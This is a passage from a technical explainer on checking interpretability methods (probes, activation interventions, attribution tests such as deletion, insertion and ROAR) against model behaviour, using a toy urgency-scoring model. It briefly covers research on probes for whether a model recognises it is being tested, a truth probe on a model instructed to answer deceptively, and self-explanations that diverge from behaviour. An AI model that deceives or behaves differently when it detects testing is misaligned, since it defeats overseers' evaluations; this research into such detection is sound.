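If a probe has learned a confound, any intervention built from that probe will also act on the confound. In the earlier toy models, with activations a for anger and d for a deadline, suppose that every angry message in the archive states a deadline and no calm one does. Anger and deadlines then always occur together, so the probe gives them equal weight and u = (1, 1)/√2. Suppose also that the urgency score is simply d. For an angry message with a deadline, removing u changes the activations from (1, 1) to (0, 0), and the score falls from 1 to 0. Removing a random direction, which is spread over thousands of unrelated activations, barely changes the score. The company would wrongly conclude that the model uses anger to score urgency, although the score depends only on the deadline.

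The company could find the mistake by testing calm messages with a deadline. Their activations are (0, 1), and removing u turns them into (−½, ½), which halves the score. Removing a direction that carried only anger would leave a calm message's activations unchanged. The company therefore needs messages that are angry without a deadline or calm with one, just as it does for a behavioural test.

The wording of prompts can have a similar influence. Many researchers use the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts as the direction, instead of fitting a probe. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined directions meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Noël wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six to present it as ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs with identical task text. Across ten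 models, directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). Directions from different pairs had a similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

Noël then scored each direction by how well it separated 400 other prompts at its best layer, in four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the wording, and was positive for 21 wordings and negative for 15. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. More test items would hardly help to rank the models reliably, but averaging over about nine wordings could, if the models differ as much as published scores imply.

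The scores were also hard to interpret. A classifier separated the 400 prompts using only their words, with an AUC of 0.993. For a version of the control task, Noël took the prompt pairs from an earlier study and chose at random which prompt in each pair counted as the test. The resulting directions contained no information about testing, but they scored 70% to 116% as high as that study's published results. The scoring method picks the best layer and ignores the sign, so even a meaningless direction scores above zero.

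Noël's main analysis covers only four related models. When Noël repeated it on two other model families, the pattern held but the effect sizes differed. Noël did not test interventions, but researchers build directions for truthfulness and for refusing requests in the same way and often intervene on them, so they should check that the result holds when the wording changes.

### Whether the intervention only does damage

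An intervention could also change the output by damaging unrelated information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites a standard from Canby and colleagues for ruling this out. An intervention should be complete, removing all of the property, and selective, leaving everything else unchanged. The paper's experiment used a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which had been told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. A second network broke the activations into 16,384 simpler features, which the researchers ranked once by alignment with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings.

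Deleting the shared features flipped the answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on the number deleted. Deleting features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, and deleting the shared features shortened the activations by only 5.7% on average, so severe damage to the model is unlikely to explain the flips.

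Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer, which makes the contrast with probe-only features look larger than it is. When they ranked features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the difference shrank, with 12% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features. On a sample of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False". They take this consistency as a sign of causal control, but a general push towards "False" would produce the same pattern.

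Laubrock credits Makelov and colleagues with identifying a subtler problem. Suppose one activation is zero for every real message, but later layers would respond to it if it were nonzero. Intervening along a direction that mixes anger with this activation will change the score, even if the model never responds to anger in ordinary use. Comparing the result with random directions would not catch this, nor would checking that the answers are well formed.

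### When answers do not use what the activations contain

Laubrock avoided part of the difficulty by using interventions that involve no probe. The study compared probes with the answers of six open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, before and after post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. In one task, the models judged whether a human or an AI wrote German texts. Since many models gave nearly every text the same answer, Laubrock measured how strongly they preferred "AI" to "human". The study reports sensitivity as d′, which corresponds to an AUC of Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The median probe reached an AUC of 0.83 on short chat messages and 0.97 on newspaper segments. Most models' answers were close to chance, and some were far below it. Qwen3 8B after post-training had an AUC of 0.24 on the newspaper segments, so it usually preferred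 "AI" more strongly for human texts than for AI ones.

Classifiers based on word frequencies did as well as the probes or better, so "encoded" here may mean little more than that the activations preserved the text's style. Laubrock's other main task, which used negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", required more than style. Probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly in all six base models. Two of the base models also answered perfectly, but the answers of OLMo 2 7B had an AUC of 0.71 and those of Apertus 1.5 8B only 0.27. After fine-tuning on example dialogues, both rose to 0.99 or above.

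To locate the change, Laubrock copied activations from the fine-tuned models into the base models, halfway through the network and only at the positions after the statement. On a subset of the statements, this raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.99 in OLMo 2 and from 0.27 to nearly 1 in Apertus. The copying doesn't use a probe, so a probe's mistakes can't affect the result. But it transfers everything at those positions, so it shows where the difference lies and not which property is responsible. Laubrock gives little weight to results from adding directions at the position where the model forms its answer. Shifting activations there from the average for false statements to the average for true ones almost has to reproduce the difference in the model's answers, whatever the cause.

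In the same study, Laubrock also used a probe to predict behaviour. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts, some human and some AI. The model's answers became almost perfect on new news texts but fell to an AUC of about 0.34 on the chats. A probe could still decode authorship on the chats with an AUC of 0.82. Laubrock suspected that the model now relied on cues that identify AI news but mislead on chats. To test this, Laubrock fitted a probe on news texts in the original base model and used it to predict how the fine-tuned model would answer on each of the 300 chats. The rank correlation was 0.68, compared with 0.04 for a model fine-tuned on random labels. Two classifiers that used only word or letter patterns from the same news texts reached correlations of 0.32 and 0.43, and the probe's correlation stayed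 at about 0.6 after adjusting for either. Laubrock already knew that the answers on the chats had reversed, so only the pattern across individual messages was a genuine prediction.

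## Checking attribution methods against behaviour

An attribution method makes predictions that a behavioural test can check. If it gives "furious" the highest score in a message, then removing "furious" should lower the model's urgency score more than removing a low-scoring word. Researchers developed the most popular checks from this idea, mainly on image classifiers, where the parts of the input are pixels. These checks must replace each deleted part with some value, and the choice of value can determine which attribution method performs best.

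### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two tests that many later papers adopted. The deletion test has five steps:

1. Rank the parts of the input by attribution score, highest first.
2. Run the model on the intact input and record its output, such as the probability of the predicted class.
3. Set the next N parts in the ranking to the replacement value, run the model again and record the output.
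4. Repeat step 3 until nothing of the original input remains.
5. Plot the outputs against the fraction of the input deleted, and compute the area under the curve.

A small area is good, because it means that the output collapsed soon after the top-ranked parts disappeared. The insertion test runs the other way. It starts from an input that consists entirely of replacement values and restores the original parts in order of rank, so a large area is good. (Papers often call these areas "AUC", but they are not the AUC of a detector.)

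Earlier checks often compared heat maps with boxes that people had drawn around objects. Petsiuk and colleagues object that a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road under it. A correct heat map would then highlight the road and get a lower score. The deletion and insertion tests avoid this problem because they depend only on the model's outputs.

The two tests in *RISE* use different replacement values. The deletion test replaces pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image, because a classifier might label an oval patch restored to a plain background as a balloon. These reasons are sensible, but they depend on judgements about how a particular kind of model reacts to damaged images.

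RISE also introduces an attribution method of the same name. The method sets random parts of an image to zero thousands of times, and scores each pixel by the model's average output over the runs in which that pixel stayed visible. On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108, against 0.122 to 0.142 for three other methods. Some of this advantage may arise because RISE and the deletion test both set pixels to zero. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because RISE also scored better on insertion, which used blur (0.727 against 0.662 to 0.694).

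### How the replacement value picks the winner

Attribution methods can disagree even on a model with two inputs. Let f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ and x = (1, 4), so the output is 7. The plain gradient is (3, 1), which ranks x₁ first, but gradient times input is (3, 4), which ranks x₂ first.

| What the test does to a feature | Change in output for x₁ | Change in output for x₂ | Method it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
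| Replaces it with 0 | 3 | 4 | Gradient times input |
| Adds noise of size 1 | 3 | 1 | Plain gradient |

Both results are correct. The output is more sensitive to x₁, but x₂ contributes more to it relative to a baseline of zero.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) extends this to every linear model f(x) = w·x + b. It defines the deletion score as the sum of the model's outputs after each step, where lower is better. Its first proposition is that when deleted features are replaced by zero, any method that ranks features by wᵢxᵢ gets the lowest score. These methods include gradient times input, integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion, which deletes one feature at a time and records the drop in output. In the example, deleting x₂ first gives a score of 3 + 0 = 3, and deleting x₁ first gives 4 + 0 = 4.

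In the second proposition, the test adds a random number ξ, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, to each "deleted" feature. Methods that rank features by wᵢ now get the lowest score. These are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

As written, this second result has the wrong sign. The noise averages ½, so adding it to a feature with a positive weight raises the output. In the example, disturbing x₁ first gives expected outputs of 8.5 and 9, which sum to 17.5, while disturbing x₂ first gives 7.5 and 9, which sum to 16.5. The ranking that puts the smallest weight first therefore gets the lowest score. The proposition's ordering is correct if the test subtracts the noise, or if all weights are positive and the test measures the size of the change regardless of direction. Either repair preserves the main conclusion that two reasonable ways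 of disturbing a feature favour different attribution methods, even in a linear model.

The second proposition is about adding noise to features, but the experiments in the same paper replace pixels with noise. In the example, replacing a feature with a random number with mean ½ changes the output by an average of 1.5 for x₁ and 3.5 for x₂. This again favours gradient times input, so a description such as "uniform noise" doesn't fully specify a test.

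### The same problem in image classifiers

In their deletion experiments, Picard and colleagues applied more than 15 attribution methods to a ResNet-50 and scored them on over 2,000 images. They tried 11 replacement values for the deleted pixels, including zero, average colours, two kinds of noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed so much with the replacement value that a researcher could make a favoured method look good by choosing the value that suited it. The ranking was equally unstable on a vision transformer, an image classifier with a different design.

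Insertion rankings were much more stable on the ResNet-50, though less so on the vision transformer. Picard and colleagues trace this stability to a flaw in insertion, although Regnault's reasoning about thermometers would count it in insertion's favour. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, which is unlike anything the model saw in training. They measured how unfamiliar an altered image was by the distance between the model's activations for it and those for the most similar training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from highly unfamiliar images, whereas most of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly natural. They conclude that insertion mainly favours methods that bring the model back to familiar inputs in a few steps. The rankings are stable because insertion favours these methods whatever the replacement value.

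It is hard to find a replacement that a model treats as empty. Many of the replacement values in the study led the ResNet-50 to confidently predict a class even when they filled the whole image. An image generator could fill the gap more naturally, but it may put back what the test removed. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that identifies huskies by the snow behind them, where the generator replaces the deleted snow with more snow.

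Existing replacement values that removed more information also produced less natural images. Picard and colleagues therefore propose computing a separate replacement image for each model to bring the activations just before the model's final layer to zero. This image offered a better compromise between removing information and keeping images natural. That is a reason to prefer it, but it doesn't show that the resulting attribution rankings are correct.

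Blücher and colleagues proposed subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. Picard and colleagues found that rankings by this difference still depended on the replacement value. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses the same difference as its main score, but computes it with two replacement values because of this sensitivity.

### When a method is built for the test

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* also introduces an attribution method that aims to optimise the insertion and deletion areas. A good score from such a method shows that the optimisation worked, but it is much weaker evidence of faithfulness than the same score from a method designed without the test in mind.

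The overlap can also be unintended. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) applies deletion to language models, removing 5% of a text's tokens (words or pieces of words) at each of 20 steps. One of the methods it discusses, Value Zeroing, directly measures how zeroing part of the input changes the model's prediction. In theory, this method should get the best possible score on a test that records changes in probability. The paper instead records whether the predicted class changes, which may reduce the advantage.

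*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) deliberately optimises the insertion curve to examine the internal computation behind a high score. It starts from the premise that a large area under this curve shows only that the restored pixels are enough to produce the output along one sequence of altered images. The model could process those images differently from the intact image.

Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two attribution methods is informative only if both use the same replacement value and alter inputs in the same way. This condition is hard to apply when comparing a method with its test, because a test that shares the method's replacement value partly repeats the method's own calculation, so a good score is weak evidence. But if the replacement values differ, a bad score may only mean that the method and the test measure different things.

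### Retraining after deletion

A drop in output after deletion has two possible causes. The deleted parts may have been important, or the model may be reacting badly to an unfamiliar input. To separate them, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed remove and retrain, or ROAR:

1. Apply an attribution method to every training and test image.
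2. In each image, replace the top-ranked pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy means a better attribution method.

The new model has been trained on images containing the replacement colour, so such images are no longer unfamiliar to it. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary test images correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a model retrained on images altered in this way still reached 63.53%. The unfamiliarity of the altered images therefore caused about 63 of the 76 percentage points lost.

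Another test used an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative. Without retraining, even the worst possible ranking, which put the four informative features last, seemed to work, because accuracy fell early as features were removed. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until the informative features started being removed.

On real images, several well-known methods did badly. Removing the pixels that the plain gradient or integrated gradients ranked highest did no more harm than removing random pixels, and often less. Two methods did far better than random. Both combine many noisy heat maps, one by averaging their squares and the other by taking their variance.

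ROAR has a more basic weakness, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, in that it tests a different model from the one the attribution method explained. Suppose the urgency model uses only anger, and an attribution method correctly identifies the angry words. If every angry message in the archive also states a deadline, a model retrained without the angry words can learn to use deadlines and be just as accurate. ROAR would then give a correct attribution a bad score. The procedure also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five models for each setting.

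Retraining can also introduce new clues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained model can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. For example, if an attribution method removes exactly the pixels of a bird, the hole is bird-shaped. In 2022, Rong and colleagues proposed a variant called ROAD (remove and debias) to reduce this leakage of information.

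Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a problem that affects both ROAR and ROAD. Before ranking the pixels, they either blurred the heat map or gave each pixel the highest value in its neighbourhood. Neither step uses the model, so neither can add information about it. Yet across 81 comparisons, blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 cases and the ROAD score in 78, while using the highest neighbouring value improved them in 74 and 76.

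This alone doesn't prove that the scores are wrong, because smoothing can make a noisy measurement more accurate without adding information. But Song and colleagues also compared two ways of deleting pixels at random from photographs of birds, neither of which used any information about the model. With half the pixels gone, retrained models reached 71% accuracy if the deleted pixels were scattered and 28% if they formed a single rectangle. The likely explanation is that neighbouring pixels contain similar information, so ROAR gives better scores to heat maps that highlight whole patches.

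They also give a small counterexample to ROAR. Suppose the input is two coin flips and the correct answer is the result of the first. Some heat maps point to the first coin and some to the second, depending on the model. A map that always points to the first coin contains no information about any model. But deleting the first coin removes all information about the answer, so replacing every heat map with this one gives a perfect ROAR score. In effect, ROAR measures whether the deleted parts were informative about the answer, which can differ from whether the original model used them. Song and colleagues tested only images, and the preference for patches may take another form in text.

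### Newer alternatives

Masked fine-tuning, from *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023), trains a language model on texts with some tokens masked, so that deleting tokens later to test an attribution doesn't produce unfamiliar inputs. The fine-tuned model performed as well as usual on all 16 datasets in the study. But the attribution checks apply only to the fine-tuned model, so the company would have to put that model into service or accept that it had checked explanations of a model other than the one it uses.

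*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) proposes a score based on single deletions, designed to keep the altered images within the model's training domain. It ranks 23 attribution methods and finds that integrated gradients can beat several methods that did better in other studies. However, single deletions can miss a feature's influence when another feature has the same effect. With the earlier toy score min(1, a + d), deleting either the anger or the deadline from a message that has both leaves the score unchanged, so the test would indicate that neither matters.

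*F-Fidelity* (2024) scores attribution methods in a way meant to be robust to unfamiliar inputs. An unusual strength of its evaluation is that the correct ranking is known. The researchers added increasing amounts of random noise to an attribution method's output, then checked whether the score ranked the versions correctly. It did so more reliably than existing scores on images, text and time series. However, detecting added noise is easier than deciding which of two undamaged methods is more faithful, which is what users usually need to do. Other researchers have scored attribution methods against rules planted in a model, which gives a more direct answer for that model.

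### Seventeen methods and twenty measures

With so many tests available, the choice of test becomes another source of error. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, examined its size with a benchmark called LATEC. It applies 17 attribution methods to models of images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, and scores them on 20 measures. Eleven of these concern faithfulness, and the others concern stability and simplicity. Some of the faithfulness ranks for images are as follows, where 1 is best and 17 is worst:

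| Method | Deletion | Insertion | ROAD | Mean rank on all 11 faithfulness measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients | 4 | 1 | 7 | 5.9 |
| Gradient times input | 5 | 8 | 15 | 7.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 5 | 12 | 7.5 |
| ScoreCAM | 13 | 9 | 3 | 7.9 |
| LIME | 17 | 17 | 10 | 14.7 |

Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over many replacement values. ScoreCAM builds its heat map from a late layer's activations. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered copies of the input. Integrated gradients and ScoreCAM have similar mean ranks, but integrated gradients ranks first and ScoreCAM thirteenth on deletion, while ScoreCAM does much better than integrated gradients on ROAD.

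Klein and colleagues also tested whether the faithfulness measures agreed on a method's rank significantly more closely than random ranks would. For image models, the measures agreed this closely in 44% of cases on average, with agreement in every case for expected gradients and in none for occlusion. Klein and colleagues recommend using many measures and reporting how much the ranks vary as well as their mean. Using many measures makes it harder to pick a convenient test, but the measures are not independent. At least six of the eleven remove or restore parts of the input in order of rank, so they may all be vulnerable to the same problem with replacement values.

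The results also don't carry over easily between data types or benchmarks. LIME did badly on images but had the best mean faithfulness rank on point clouds. LATEC found no substantial gain in faithfulness from combining noisy heat maps, although this technique had done so well under ROAR. Since LATEC only compares methods with each other, a high rank doesn't establish that a method is faithful. It doesn't cover language models, so the company can't use it to choose a method for its urgency model.

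Some of the disagreement may come from the concept of faithfulness itself. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs eight criteria and argues that the concept leaves important choices open. Some criteria require attribution scores to predict how much the output will change, while others require only that disturbing the top-ranked parts has a large effect. In the linear example, the attribution scores (3, 4) and (1, 100) both rank x₂ first, so they get the same deletion score, but only (3, 4) correctly predicts the changes when each feature is set to zero.

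### Letting the question choose the replacement

The company can choose a replacement value more easily than researchers who study images, because it wants to know what the urgency score would have been if the customer had written calmly. It can therefore replace angry phrases with calm ones instead of zeros or blanks. If a message has several angry phrases, staff can replace them in order of attribution score and check whether the urgency score falls faster than when they replace them in random order. After each replacement, the message should still read like something a customer might send.

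Integrated gradients can also use the calm version as its replacement value if the two versions have the same number of tokens. Its scores then add up to f(angry version) − f(calm version), the difference the paired-message test measures. The mathematics guarantees this match, apart from small approximation errors, so the company should not count it as agreement between two methods. Comparing the scores of individual phrases with the effects of replacing only some of them is informative, because the formula doesn't guarantee that those will match.

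## Comparing probes with attribution, and reading disagreements among all three

A probe for anger returns one number per message and an attribution method returns one number per word, so the company can't compare their results directly. It can attribute the probe's score to the words of the message, then compare the resulting map with the map for the urgency score. It can also remove the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the urgency map changes.

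### Two maps of one message

The probe's score before squashing is s = w·h + b. Like the urgency score f, it is a function of the input, so the same attribution method can explain either. With gradient times input, the two maps consist of

xᵢ · ∂s/∂xᵢ for the probe and xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ for the output.

If the model uses anger to judge urgency, the words that raise the probe's score should also tend to raise the urgency score. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) used gradients to trace probes' decisions to individual words, and then to investigate why the probes did better at some layers than others.

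The comparison assumes that the probe has not learned a confound and that both maps use the same method and replacement value. The maps can also match because both depend on the layers below the probe, so a word that strongly affects all the activations will tend to get a large score in both, whatever the probe detects. The company should therefore draw further maps for a politeness probe and for some random directions, and check that the urgency map resembles the anger map more closely than these controls. Even then, a word such as "immediately" can signal both anger and a deadline, so it may stand out in both maps when the model uses only the deadline.

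In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) used the same method to attribute a toxicity probe's score and the model's next token to internal features rather than words. They then deleted the features that mattered for only one of the two. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, deleting the probe-only features cut the average probe score from 102.5 to 41.3 and changed none of the next tokens. Deleting the output-only features changed every next token but left the average probe score almost unchanged at 101.8. The separation was weaker for truthfulness. Deleting the probe-only features changed 25% of the next tokens in Gemma, and it had almost no effect on the probe score in Llama-3.2-1B.

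Palit and colleagues conclude that "knowing and saying" rely on distinct circuits. But they selected features that influenced one target and not the other, so some separation was bound to appear. Deleting the features that influenced both lowered the toxicity score even further, to 36.5, and changed 38% of the tokens. Toxicity may also be irrelevant to the next word after many prompts, such as a neutral report that quotes an insult.

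Their maps also helped check the probes. The most informative feature for the sentiment probe responded almost equally to positive and negative texts, so it probably detected the type of text rather than its sentiment. One of the main features for truthfulness responded to place names, which were common in the false statements.

A simpler map colours each word by the probe's score on the activations there. This shows where the model holds information about anger, which may be at a later word than the ones that express it. Such maps are also noisy. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) found that many words in a passage labelled as joyful scored no higher for joy than words outside it. Their attribution maps were more faithful when they attributed the scores at the few highest-scoring positions than when they used a single direction for the whole dataset.

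### Removing the direction and redrawing the map

For the other comparison, the company removes the probe's direction u, as in an ordinary intervention, and computes the urgency map again. Suppose the layers after the probe are linear, so that the output is g·h plus a constant. Removing u then changes the score of each input number by

−(u·g) · xᵢ · ∂(u·h)/∂xᵢ.

The last two factors are the probe's map, and u·g measures how strongly the output depends on the direction. In this case, the new map adds nothing to what the company could learn from the probe map and the intervention.

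Because real models are not linear, the new map can show something that the intervention's effect on the score does not. Take the earlier toy score min(1, a + d) and a message with both anger and a deadline. Removing the anger leaves the score at 1, as it would if the model did not use anger. Integrated gradients with a replacement value of zero credits anger and the deadline with ½ each before the removal, and the deadline with the full 1 afterwards. This shift shows that anger could also have produced the same score without the deadline.

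This comparison assumes that the removal affects only anger and that the later layers respond normally, so it needs the same controls as any other intervention on a probe's direction. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) describes a related technique that leaves the activations unchanged and lets the gradient pass only through those that represent a chosen concept. It can estimate, for example, how much the word "delicious" affects a predicted review rating through the model's representation of food. Researchers must already know which activations represent the concept to use this technique.

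### Eight patterns and what they could mean

For the urgency model, the behavioural test counts as a yes if calmer wording lowers the urgency score, and attribution counts as a yes if the angry words get high positive attributions. The probe counts as a yes if it can decode anger at a point where anger could still affect the urgency score, and does so better than a classifier given only the words.

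The comparison with the words is necessary because a raw probe score has no fixed meaning. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes placing it between a floor, which is what a chosen set of simple inputs already predicts, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

share of headroom recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

In one experiment, Garg trained models to estimate an average effect from several scientific studies. When the data changed, a probe's R², the share of variance it explained, fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The share of headroom the probe captured rose from 0.78 to 0.82, so the lower R² did not show that the representation had deteriorated. A change in the data can therefore turn a probe's result from positive to negative.

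| Behaviour | Probe | Attribution | Most plausible readings | Experiment to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The model uses anger, or all three methods respond to deadlines | Vary anger and deadlines separately |
| Yes | Yes | No | The model uses anger but the gradient is saturated, or the rewriting changed something else | Start integrated gradients from the calm version and see which phrases get the credit |
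| Yes | No | Yes | The model reacts to certain words, or it encodes anger in a form the probe can't detect | Express anger without those words |
| Yes | No | No | The rewriting also removed something else, such as capital letters, or the probe and the gradient both missed the anger | Add the suspected confound to calm messages |
| No | Yes | Yes | Another cue had already pushed the score to its maximum, or the attribution is misleading | Test messages with no deadline |
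| No | Yes | No | The model encodes anger without using it, or uses it only on messages outside the test | Test messages with no other reason for a flag, then intervene on the probe's direction |
| No | No | Yes | The replacement value produced the result, or the words matter for another reason | Repeat the attribution with calm phrases as replacements |
| No | No | No | The model ignores anger, or the tests were too weak | Repeat all three tests on a property that the model definitely uses |

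These readings are starting points, and real results will often be borderline. If each method is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 51% of the time. The company should therefore repeat a surprising result before looking for a deeper explanation.

### The disagreement problem

The attribution column treats attribution as a single method, but different attribution methods often give different results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all thought that the raw scores of different methods were not comparable, and instead compared the top features, their order and their signs.

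Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. The simplest is feature agreement, the overlap between the k highest-ranked features of methods A and B:

|topₖ(A) ∩ topₖ(B)| / k.

Stricter versions also require the shared features to have the same rank, the same sign or both. The remaining two measures compare rankings of any chosen set of features.

For a model that classified news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put the same word at the same rank in fewer than 10% of the top 11 places. Chance would give about 2%, since the texts averaged 44 words. Chance agreement matters even more for the data on criminal defendants, which had only seven features. Any two methods must share at least three of their top five features, and two random rankings would share 71% of them on average. Agreement on images depended on whether the methods scored whole regions or single pixels.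 LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on regions, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 on pixels.

Practitioners had no good way to resolve such conflicts. In 86% of responses to a follow-up study, they either described an arbitrary rule, such as relying on a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

Some of these disagreements arise because the methods measure different things, not because any of them is wrong. On the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The earlier linear example produced the same split. Simulations in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) also show that a relevant feature can become irrelevant when the replacement value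 changes.

Newer work also finds actual bias in attribution methods. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested six of them on two language classifiers, using natural text and artificial sequences of punctuation marks. The method whose explanations diverged most from the others was also the most biased towards particular words or positions. Kamp's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Interpreting the Methods that Interpret Language Models*, also traces disagreements to systematic biases in both models and methods.

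Researchers have also measured other kinds of disagreement. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models on 24 datasets and found that models with the same predictions could have very different attributions, especially if one was a decision-tree model and the other linear. These attributions can both be correct, since models that agree on the data can respond differently to the altered inputs that attribution methods use. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) asked language models to explain their own judgements about whether two records described the same thing. For ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1, the features the models rated as important often differed from those they would change to reverse the answer. Claude-4.6 was more consistent.

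### Separating error from a difference in question

Sarpong and Commey propose four steps for investigating a disagreement between attribution methods:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same parts.
2. Compare their replacement values and the ways they define a missing part.
3. Rerun each method with more computation to measure its approximation error.
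4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the methods match on all of these points.

When a model writes text, an attribution method can credit words the model wrote itself. For example, if the urgency model wrote a short explanation before its score, the method might give most of the credit to the word "furious" in that explanation. Treating this as evidence of which of the customer's words mattered would be a mistake, which *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) calls the self-attribution fallacy. The paper argues that researchers should evaluate a method only against the question it was set up to answer.

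Replacement values are also hard to match across models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a mask token as the replacement because its model learned during training to treat that token as missing information. Most language models are trained to predict one word after another and never learn such a token.

More computation reduces random error but not systematic bias. Agreement between attribution methods does not prove that the bias is gone either, because developers can train a model so that the methods agree on it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes the amount of disagreement an adjustable part of training.

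### What a conflict leaves undecided

The company's methods may still conflict after it has established that they address the same question. The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that a claim makes predictions only together with other assumptions, so a failed prediction doesn't show whether the claim or one of the assumptions is false. If the model uses anger, calmer wording should lower the urgency score, provided that the rewriting removed the anger, that no other cue was keeping the score at its maximum, and that what staff call anger is a single property. If the score doesn't fall, the fault could be in the method, the claim or the concept of anger.

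Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, discusses this problem for tests of abilities such as reasoning. A nomological network, an idea from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, is a set of expected relations between a property, other properties and test results. For example, reasoning might be expected to correlate positively with working memory but be unrelated to emotional intelligence. If a model then scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, either the tests or the network must change. Freiesleben thinks researchers should often doubt the tests first, since they are still learning how to design them. Changing the network also has the drawback of changing what "reasoning" means.

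The company can write a similar network for anger before it runs any tests. Insults should raise the probe's output, apologies should lower it, and a deadline alone should leave it unchanged. The psychologist Denny Borsboom objects to such networks because correlations can't validate a test. He argues that a test is valid only if a real property causes its scores. Freiesleben replies that the expected correlations are at least necessary, and doubts that interpretability research can yet establish more for complex abilities like reasoning. The claim about anger is narrower, and the company can intervene on activations, so its network can also include causal predictions.

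How much a conflicting result should count against a claim depends on how well the company has tested the method that produced it. Suppose the claim has a prior probability of 0.8. A sound method gives a positive result exactly when the claim is true, and a faulty one is equally likely to give a positive or negative result either way. A negative result then lowers the claim's probability to 0.5 if the method has a 60% chance of being sound, and to 0.09 if it has a 95% chance.

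Some rules follow for deciding what to revise, with the cheapest checks first:

1. Repeat the measurements with new messages and a refitted probe.
2. Test each method on a property that the model definitely uses and on one that it can't use, such as random labels. Doubt a method that fails before doubting the claim.
3. If the methods pass and the conflict remains, narrow the claim, for example from "the model uses anger" to "insults raise the urgency score".
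4. Revise the concept if reliable methods keep splitting it. Suppose probes trained on insults fail on cold, polite complaints, probes trained on those complaints fail on insults, and only insults raise the score. "Anger" then covers two properties of this model.
5. Accept a revision only if it makes a new prediction that turns out to be correct. Otherwise the company could save any claim by blaming a method.

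### Othello-GPT

In research on Othello-GPT, a language model trained on the board game Othello, revising the concept resolved one such conflict. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained the model on lists of moves, without the rules or any picture of the board, and then investigated whether it kept track of the board.

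The model predicts legal moves more than 99% of the time, but this alone doesn't show that it represents the board, because it might rely on statistical patterns in the move lists. Li and colleagues found that nonlinear probes could decode whether each square was black, white or empty, while linear probes did much worse. They then changed the activations until the probe decoded a board that differed in one square, and the model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board.

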